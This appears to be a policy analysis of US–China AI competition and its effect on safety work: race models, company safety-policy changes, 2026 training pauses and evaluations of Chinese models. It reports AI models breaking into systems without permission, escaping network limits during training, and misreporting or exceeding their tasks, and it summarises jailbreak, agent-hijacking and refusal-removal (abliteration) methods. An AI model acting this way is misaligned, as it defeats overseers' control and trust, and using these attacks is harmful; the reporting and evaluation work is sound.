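Equally matched states face a trust dilemma under a wide range of conditions. A clear lead removes the dilemma, but a leader that fears disaster may then pause while a less worried laggard keeps racing, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. The leader accepts the lower odds because joining the race would make a disaster more likely. Aschenbrenner's hope that a clear American lead would persuade China to negotiate fits the model only if China also thinks a disaster would be very bad.

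If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, equal states can agree to a moratorium once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also makes a moratorium easier, because each state is less confident that racing will bring victory. A lower risk of losing control makes it harder. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, *C* would have to reach 2.9.

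The 15% figure is a judgment based on surveys of researchers, and governments may not share it. The paper's evidence that officials are taking the danger more seriously comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, before Trump called safety warnings a conspiracy. The model also assumes that each state chooses only once and that the race ends when one of them wins. In practice, a state that lost the race could still build its own system and lose control of it.

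### People playing a race game

People don't always respond to risk in the way these models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which pairs of players acted as AI companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them by one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them by one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

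Only the winner risked losing all their earnings for playing unsafe. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if they had played unsafe in every round, and a third of that if they had done so in a third of the rounds.

In theory, players should start recklessly at a risk of 60% and cautiously at 90%, and then copy their opponent in both cases. The experiment found no clear difference between the two risk levels. Players' unsafe choices were instead linked to what their opponent had just done, whether they were ahead or behind, and how they themselves had started. Domingos and Han found these links afterwards, in exploratory analysis, so the links are less certain than a result they had set out to test.

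The rules may explain part of this. If both players are safe for nine rounds, they share the prize and earn 59 each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against an opponent who makes none will win the whole prize, and can expect to earn about 99 even in the 90% version. An occasional unsafe choice is therefore profitable at any risk level if the opponent doesn't respond, so it makes sense for players to watch their opponent closely.

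The case against racing depends on the idea that rivals respond to each other's restraint or haste, and the experiment offers some support for it. The experiment is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a setback in the game harms only the winner. Governments might be more careful if a disaster would ruin everyone, or they might leave prevention to others. Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game, but those that recalled the rules sometimes lost track of the score, so they can't substitute for human players.

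### Whether information helps

More information makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* and makes restraint easier in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The two results are compatible because the competitors learn different things at different times. Armstrong's teams learn how capable everyone is, then choose their precautions once. They can't make or enforce promises, so a team that discovers a close rival responds by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is speeding up while they can still respond, so a firm gains less by cheating.

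The distinction Emery-Xu et al. draw between more and less decisive races explains most of the remaining difference between their results and those of Armstrong et al. The race in Armstrong et al. is as decisive as possible, and Emery-Xu et al. also find that public information can do harm in such races. When a small lead matters less, the benefit of learning that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of learning that the rival is close.

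In practice, an inspector who checks a developer's pace will also learn how good its models are. The effect of inspections therefore depends on whether rivals have already agreed on limits. Inspections that enforce a limit can support restraint, but publishing a ranking of models during a close race with no limit could make both sides less careful.

### Which assumptions fit the United States and China

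The models differ most on whether competitors can revise their decisions. The United States and China can change their policies every month, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than Armstrong's. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a few decisions made in a short time might settle the outcome, and Armstrong's model would fit better. A small lead would also be far more decisive than it is now.

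Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might also apply to the two countries. Rival governments care a great deal about relative power, so each side's progress hurts the other almost as much as it helps itself. This difference from firms may make pacing easier. If β rises from 1 to 1.8 in the example, the lower threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because two rivals gain very little from racing if they stay level. Pacing is then possible at much lower levels of danger. But the upper threshold stays at 1, so hostile rivals still need to trust or watch each other over a wide range of danger levels.

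The firms in the model also agree on how dangerous the technology is, whereas governments act on their own beliefs about the danger. If Trump or Xi thinks the hazard is low, he will behave like a firm in the top row of the table, even if the true hazard is very high. Better evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint more than better monitoring would, since monitoring won't make a government hold back if it sees no danger.

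The United States and China each have several competing developers, so neither country is a single player. Gan's results suggest that voluntary promises by one or two American companies would not be enough to stop the rest from racing, and the same is probably true of Chinese developers.

Finally, a follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model can go just as fast when the leader slows down. Chinese developers partly depend on American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. If a follower slows by a fraction *k* of the leader's slowdown, the leader loses less by going first, and it will slow down alone when:

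λ > (1 − *g*)(α − *k*β)

If copying closes half the gap, as in one version of the earlier calculation, *k* is 0.5 and the threshold in the original example falls from 1 to 0.75. The United States would then have reason to slow down first at a lower level of danger than a leader whose rival was fully independent.

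## Whether competition has changed safety work and release dates

Most formal models predict that developers with a close rival will hurry and take fewer precautions. Since January 2025, American companies have promised earlier releases, loosened their safety policies, paused training and dropped a planned model. These decisions allow only a rough check of the prediction, because OpenAI and Anthropic had rivals in both China and the United States and might have made some of these decisions without any rivals.

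### Earlier releases and shorter tests

A week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. He added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. This is the clearest case of a Chinese model changing an American company's schedule. DeepSeek's app had become the top free app in Apple's store the weekend before, so OpenAI could lose users as well as prestige.

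The change's effect on safety is harder to determine, because a company can bring a release forward by skipping tests or by spending less time on marketing. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after Altman's post, so the model must already have been nearly ready, and DeepSeek can't have moved its release by much. Later releases may have moved further, but Altman didn't say which ones he meant. He was also replying in public to a rival that had embarrassed his company, so he had reason to sound energetic.

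The Decoder noted reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. R1 had existed for only three of those 25 months, so the shortening may have begun well before OpenAI had a close Chinese rival.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, gives a technical reason for testing differently. It says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so the company had built automated tests that could keep up with "this faster cadence". Automation can make testing quicker without making it worse. But OpenAI chose the faster cadence, and a company with no competitors could have released fewer versions and tested each for longer.

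### Permission to loosen safeguards

The same update dealt with what OpenAI would do if a rival were less careful. Its framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its own. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

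- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI adopted this clause less than three months after R1 was released, but the clause doesn't mention any country, and xAI or Meta could trigger it as easily as DeepSeek. R1 was unlikely to trigger it because it was so weak at agentic tasks.

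The last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards below each other's, but it lets the least careful developer determine the minimum that OpenAI must exceed. If that developer publishes its weights, users can remove the model's refusals, so almost any safeguard at OpenAI would be more protective. The first condition also becomes easier to meet, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when one is already free to download. A Chinese company that released a highly capable open model could therefore greatly change what OpenAI's rules allow, even if it took none of OpenAI's customers.

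OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment.

A company under pressure may also read an ambiguous rule in its own favour. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the rule applied only to models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that this model had not shown the second ability. The wording allows either reading, because the framework requires a report on such safeguards for any model with High capability but does so in an entry about long-range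 autonomy. We cannot tell from the dispute whether competition influenced OpenAI's reading, and nothing about it suggests that Chinese competition played a part.

By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may remove the competitor clause. In the old version, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August, before finishing a new version, the company concluded that its Astra model might already have reached that level.

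### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore preparing for a rival it expected to have, and it did not claim that any existing company had forced the change.

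The new policy makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. The first two rows of the table concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could make AI progress twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024.

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
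| Competitors are careful | "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | "strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

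American competition alone is enough to cancel the promise in the first row. As long as OpenAI or Google is about level with Anthropic, Anthropic can't have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, even if every Chinese developer disappeared.

Chinese developers matter more in the second row. Even if all the American companies were careful, one careless Chinese developer that was about to build such a model would release Anthropic from its promise. The policy doesn't define "soon", so it is unclear whether a gap of six or seven months would qualify. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, but the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

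In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Second, the political climate was against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One of these requirements was to secure models against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". None of the three reasons mentions China directly, and the third would apply even to a developer with no competitors.

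GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A monopolist would also have this incentive, but competition strengthens it because a rival can use a pause to get ahead.

Anthropic had also relaxed its rules before without citing a rival. In October 2024, three months before the release of R1, it lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It said the shorter deadline had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger set of safeguards, it decided that the security measures among them did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, because the dangers in question did not depend much on whether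 an employee stole a model. Both explanations may be sound, and both changes made the policy easier to follow. A looser rule is therefore weak evidence of competitive pressure unless something links it to a competitor.

Competition has sometimes made safety policies stricter. Anthropic released its first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and credits its own example, though it has an interest in claiming that influence.

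### The pauses of 2026

When the Chinese model Kimi K3 was released on 16 July 2026, the American lead on some popular tests looked smaller than ever. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training, which suggests that a close Chinese rival does not make it impossible for American companies to pause.

The causes were accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by AISI.

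OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, which is early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it wanted time to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The table also draws on Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

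| Announced | Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Some work resumed fairly quickly, but much of the work on Astra had not resumed by the announcement |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold at the announcement |
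| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some of it |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | No end date given |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI's announcement of 18 August does not name a competitor. But at a press briefing, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. He treated progress by other developers, wherever they were, as a reason to do more safety work, whereas theories of competition usually predict that rivalry reduces it. However, the company was also explaining itself after an accident.

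On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes reported its actions inaccurately and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there’s a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

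The scrapped model was an improved version of a product OpenAI already had, so the decision was a smaller sacrifice than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was already out, OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI could have made the same decision for commercial reasons.

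These cases refute the strong claim that companies can't stop while China is close. They are much weaker evidence that companies could stop for as long as Amodei thinks safety work needs. OpenAI's two timed pauses add up to 25 days, and most other work continued. Even if OpenAI had stopped everything while Chinese developers continued at full speed, it would have lost less than a month of a six- or seven-month lead. The pauses also followed embarrassing accidents under public scrutiny, and the two companies' pauses overlapped or nearly did, which made it less likely that either would lose much ground to the other.

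OpenAI has since described a more lasting change. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but not by how much. If OpenAI published when each model finished training, outsiders could check whether the wait before release had grown.

The accidents are limited evidence of how competition affects safety work. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. A company in a hurry might limit its monitoring in this way to save time, but so might a company that had misjudged where the danger lay. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company added tests for the behaviour but still finds it hard to detect. More time for the audits would have helped only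 if the auditors had known what to look for.

Anthropic's pause also shows that a written policy can be a poor guide to what a company will do. The company paused six months after dropping its pledge to do so. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. Outsiders can't rely on a company to pause when the decision is left to its own judgment.

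### What companies spend on safety

If competition took money and people away from safety work, budgets and staffing ought to reflect it, but the figures companies have given are too poor to show whether this has happened. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute used to run the models it monitors. This is substantial, but it is a smaller share of the company's total compute. If the monitored work took up half of that total, monitoring would add 10% to it.

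Gizmodo reports that Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to "security, reliability, and privacy" starting in early April 2026. The company has at least about 2,800 employees, so those engineers are at most about 5% of its staff. The transfer began three months before Kimi K3 appeared and around when Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos, which suggests that Anthropic was responding to its own model's abilities.

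These numbers can't be compared, because one measures computing and the other measures staffing. Both come from the companies themselves, and neither has an earlier figure for comparison. They are also poor measures of alignment research, because a product engineer who makes Claude's servers more reliable is not studying whether Claude pursues the wrong goals. Gan had no measurement of how much of their compute companies use for safety and had to assume 5%. Detecting an effect of Chinese competition would require the same measure, with the same definition of safety, from before and after R1.

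Chinese competition has had a clearer effect on prices. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models. 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型降價搶客* attributes the price competition to pressure from low-priced Chinese models. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to use than its predecessor, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost 50% less than theirs. OpenAI's launch came two days after its model got around the network restrictions. On the day of the launch, the company also said it would let outside evaluators examine its models during training.

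Chinese models attract customers because they can cost much less. Polsia, a startup in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 a month by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article published by El Financiero. In a test for the same article, several models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Claude Fable 5 for $48.99.

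Cutting expensive safeguards would save a company little compared with that price difference, even if price pressure tempted it to do so. If Fable 5 carried the same 20% overhead as OpenAI's monitored research, and Anthropic removed it and lowered the price in proportion, the website would cost about $41, still more than three times as much as with Kimi K3. OpenAI had a better way to compete, because its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna built the site for $4.35, close to the $4.08 it cost with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Chinese prices therefore give American companies a strong reason to release cheap models but only a weak reason to stop monitoring them.

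### China as an argument in Washington

Competition with China may affect safety most through politics. A rule that applied to all American companies would remove much of the pressure they put on each other, but American politicians, including Trump, have often resisted such rules, arguing that the rules would help China.

Anthropic's rewrite shows how this can affect a company's own policy. One of its reasons was that politicians had begun to prioritize "AI competitiveness and economic growth", while discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require every developer to adopt safeguards that were too burdensome for one to adopt alone. When that looked unlikely, it stopped promising to adopt them by itself. If fear of China helped prevent those requirements, China influenced Anthropic's policy without any Chinese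 company taking its customers or threatening its lead.

It is unclear how much that fear explains the absence of rules. Trump dismisses warnings about AI, so he would probably oppose strict rules even if China had no AI industry. The China argument also has not stopped all regulation. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice includes similar commitments. These disclosures take developers little time. Politicians may find the China argument more persuasive against a rule that would slow companies down.

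The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits that pattern. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI, as Gan points out. An audit could find a weakness like the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before a model exploited it, but it would not slow AI development.

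The lack of a limit on speed matters because the companies at the American frontier were already taking part in the accord and could have accepted a common limit without falling behind one another. If competition among them were the only obstacle, this was a good opportunity to remove it. The government may have feared that China would overtake a slower American industry, which would explain the lack of a limit. But it would also be explained by a government that saw no danger in speed, or by companies that could agree only on measures that demanded little of them. The accord doesn't show which explanation is right.

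Bloomberg Businessweek reported that American AI companies had invoked competition with China while moving ahead at full speed, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI came to support some kind of slowdown after their models behaved in disturbing ways. Chinese models had not lost ground in the meantime. This behavior had made the danger look greater, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, too, restraint becomes more attractive when the danger looks greater. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed willing to follow, and the three companies have not accepted a binding limit.

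### The same pressure in China

Chinese developers are in a price war at home, which gives them at least as much reason to hurry as Western developers. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, currently sees no clear route to profit for any of them. A company that loses money on every customer can't easily delay a release for a month of extra testing while a rival takes its users.

Their release dates are consistent with that pressure but do not prove it. Moonshot and DeepSeek released important models four days apart in April 2026. One may have hurried to avoid being overshadowed by the other, but OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day in September, and close dates can also be coincidence. Showing that a Chinese company had shortened its tests would require knowing when it finished training a model, which tests it ran and how long they usually took. Scaling01 guesses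 that more thorough testing adds about a month to American releases, but that is a comparison between the two countries and doesn't show whether Chinese testing has become shorter as competition has grown.

A shortage of chips, not safety concerns, caused Zhipu's delay, the best-documented Chinese delay of the autumn. The delay could give Zhipu's staff more time to test finished models, or the shortage could leave them too little compute to run the tests.

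Chinese developers did not visibly slow down either when American companies paused. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. But this is a poor test of whether one company's restraint leads others to slow down. Both companies had probably started work on those models before they heard of the pauses, and the pauses were too short to persuade anyone that the race had changed. The American companies were also still releasing new models.

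### How much of the pressure is Chinese

If Chinese models had stayed several years behind, Altman would not have had to promise earlier releases in January 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably charge more today. OpenAI might well have shortened its tests anyway, because it seems to have started doing so while all of its close rivals were American. It could also still have wanted a clause about reckless competitors. Anthropic would still have faced companies that could overtake it during a pause, and the accidents of 2026 would still have led to pauses.

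Most of the direct pressure on testing and release dates therefore seems to come from domestic competitors. This agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader's caution depends on how close the second team is. The leading American companies are close to one another, while Chinese developers trail by months. An American company that paused for two months would risk losing its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up.

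The evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on China's share of the competitive pressure. Companies rarely name the rival they have in mind, and the few that do may be making excuses. China's share could be larger than the cases suggest, because each extra competitor may add to the pressure even if it isn't the closest rival. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one more willing to race if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same.

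Chinese competition would also matter more if American companies agreed to slow down together. They would then have little to fear from each other, and how long they could wait would depend mainly on how soon Chinese developers would catch up. At present, that risk serves mostly as a reason American politicians give for not imposing a common rule.

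## How careful Chinese developers and regulators are

The danger of letting a Chinese developer catch up depends partly on what it would do with a dangerous model. Amodei's case for an American lead works only if Chinese companies are less careful than American companies are in practice. The case for several comparable powers requires Chinese developers to be careful enough that having them near the frontier makes the world safer. Most of the evidence is about misuse, and much less of it shows whether Chinese developers could keep control of a very capable system.

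### DeepSeek's weak refusals

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, including the open-weight gpt-oss. In one test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

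CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how serious the problem is. It could mean that American agents followed the instructions 0.5% of the time and DeepSeek's 6%, or that the rates were 8% and 96%.

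The Commerce Department used these results to promote American AI, so independent tests are useful. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own online service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly. Under three simple attacks, it complied 98% to 100% of the time on every subject, including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One of the attacks had circulated on social media for an older DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

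DeepSeek could have put extra filters on its own service, so open weights don't explain this failure. FAR.AI's results show that V4 Pro is easy to misuse, but not how much easier than its American rivals, because FAR.AI didn't run the same attacks on them.

### Mixed results for newer models

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did better on some tests. The table gives the main security results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

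| Test | What CAISI did | How GLM-5.2 responded |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with known attacks | Hid the most effective of 31 public attacks in emails, calendar events and documents | It never obeyed |
| Hijacking with new attacks | Used software to search for attacks tailored to each model | It held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |
| Malicious cyber requests | Made 30 requests with a clearly harmful purpose, with and without jailbreaks | It refused most of them |
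| Writing exploits | Set ten long tasks without an openly malicious purpose | It never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Asked questions from a private list | It answered more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones |

Zhipu has a commercial reason to prevent hijacking, because hijacked agents harm its own customers. Refusing questions about biology mostly protects other people. This difference may help explain why GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking, but one model isn't enough to establish a pattern.

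The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a worse result from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both good and bad purposes. This is compatible with CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests, because those requests stated their harmful purpose, which an attacker can leave out. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

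CAISI's comparison is uneven because it tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Customers of Zhipu's online service might get different results. CAISI's choice is still reasonable for judging misuse, since an attacker can download the model too. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct.

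The biggest omission is loss of control. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test whether the model would deceive its developers or resist correction. CAISI's pages on V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking have no results on hijacking or jailbreaks either.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes an independent tracker, launched in late 2026, that compares how models behave as agents. The tracker found wide differences, and open-weight models did worst. Since the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from Chinese developers being less careful.

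### What happens to safeguards on open weights

Companies train closed models to refuse dangerous requests and add other safeguards, such as software that screens questions and answers. They can also close a suspicious customer's account. When a company publishes a model's weights, only the trained refusals come with them. People who run the model on their own computers can leave out the screening software, and the developer can't see what they ask.

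Users can also remove the model's refusals, because they can change its weights. One way is to train the model a little more on examples of obedient answers. Researchers found another in 2024, when they showed that refusals in many open models depend largely on a single pattern of internal activity. A user can suppress that pattern without much damage to the model's other abilities, a method called abliteration. CAISI did not try abliteration on GLM-5.2, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

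Strong refusals in open-weight models, whether American or Chinese, therefore help mainly against people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Better refusals would make Chinese models safer for ordinary users, but a competent terrorist group would be limited mostly by the model's knowledge and capabilities.

A developer can reduce that ability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI and AISI reported in 2025 that small models trained this way still answered questions about biological threats poorly after 10,000 steps of further training on relevant texts. The models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the question. The method is harder to apply to hacking, because much of the knowledge used to attack software is also useful for repairing it.

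Publishing weights also means that nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, as Struppek and colleagues point out. When testers find a new jailbreak for a closed model, its developer can block it for everyone. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of how long a new hacking ability stays behind safeguards that a developer can enforce.

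Some defenders benefit from models with weaker safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after guardrails stopped American models from helping. It also cites researchers who found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Neither case shows whether defenders or attackers gain more overall.

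### Two weeks' delay

The clearest case of a Chinese company holding back a model for safety is Zhipu's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would publish them two weeks after the model itself because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It wanted to use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, and it gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people altered or used the weights once they were public.

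*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that customers could already use the model through Zhipu's paid services. It contrasts the temporary delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's approach, which requires organisations to register before using the most capable hacking models. Anthropic also waited about two months after announcing Mythos Preview before releasing a safeguarded successor to the public, and kept the successor's weights private.

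The model's ability rose sharply over the two weeks. On a test of writing exploits, Zhipu reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Its figures look credible, because the 32.2% it gave Kimi K3 on the same test nearly matches the joint British and American result. The improvement was partly deliberate, since Zhipu had trained the model to look for flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. A careful developer might have decided before training how much hacking ability it was willing to publish.

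Moonshot faced a similar decision in July, when UK AISI and CAISI published their findings about K3's safeguards four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot released them that month anyway. This isn't strong evidence of recklessness, because K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, and users would have removed stronger refusals once the weights were public. Alibaba has kept the weights of its largest Qwen 4 model private, but this also protects its revenue.

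More capable models already existed when these companies released theirs, so each release added less danger than it would have if the model had been the first of its kind. No Chinese company has yet had to decide what to do with the most dangerous model in the world. Zhipu's delay shows that at least one of them will wait briefly for safety, but it is unknown how long any of them would wait if it were ahead.

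### Promises and published plans

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. The commitments include having a safety team and testing models for dangers, but they contain little about what a company should do if it finds any.

As of 3 June 2026, none of the three had published a safety framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu had joined Western companies in pledging to publish one by February 2025, setting out the risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Mistral signed the same pledge and had not published a framework either. The index doesn't cover Moonshot.

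There is some evidence of safety work inside the companies. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated R1 about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when combined with a separate filter. The paper came out eight months after the model, and people who download R1 can leave the filter out. Alibaba has two safety teams, one for its Qwen models and one for security across the company. Reviewers for the index thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which AI agents acted without permission. They also credited Zhipu with measures against threats from models it uses internally.

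The most detailed Chinese plan comes from outside the leading companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, a "yellow line" gives early warning and a "red line" marks a risk that developers should not accept.

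Researchers at the laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines. They found that none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. They could not rule out that some had also crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry. They also tested for deception and self-copying, two warning signs of loss of control that CAISI left out of its assessment of GLM-5.2. These tests are good evidence that some Chinese researchers take such dangers seriously. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory can't stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from releasing a model.

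### The safety index

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index. They used public evidence and a survey, without fixed weights for the measures. The overall score is the average of the scores in six areas, four of which are shown in the table. It ranges from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
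| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

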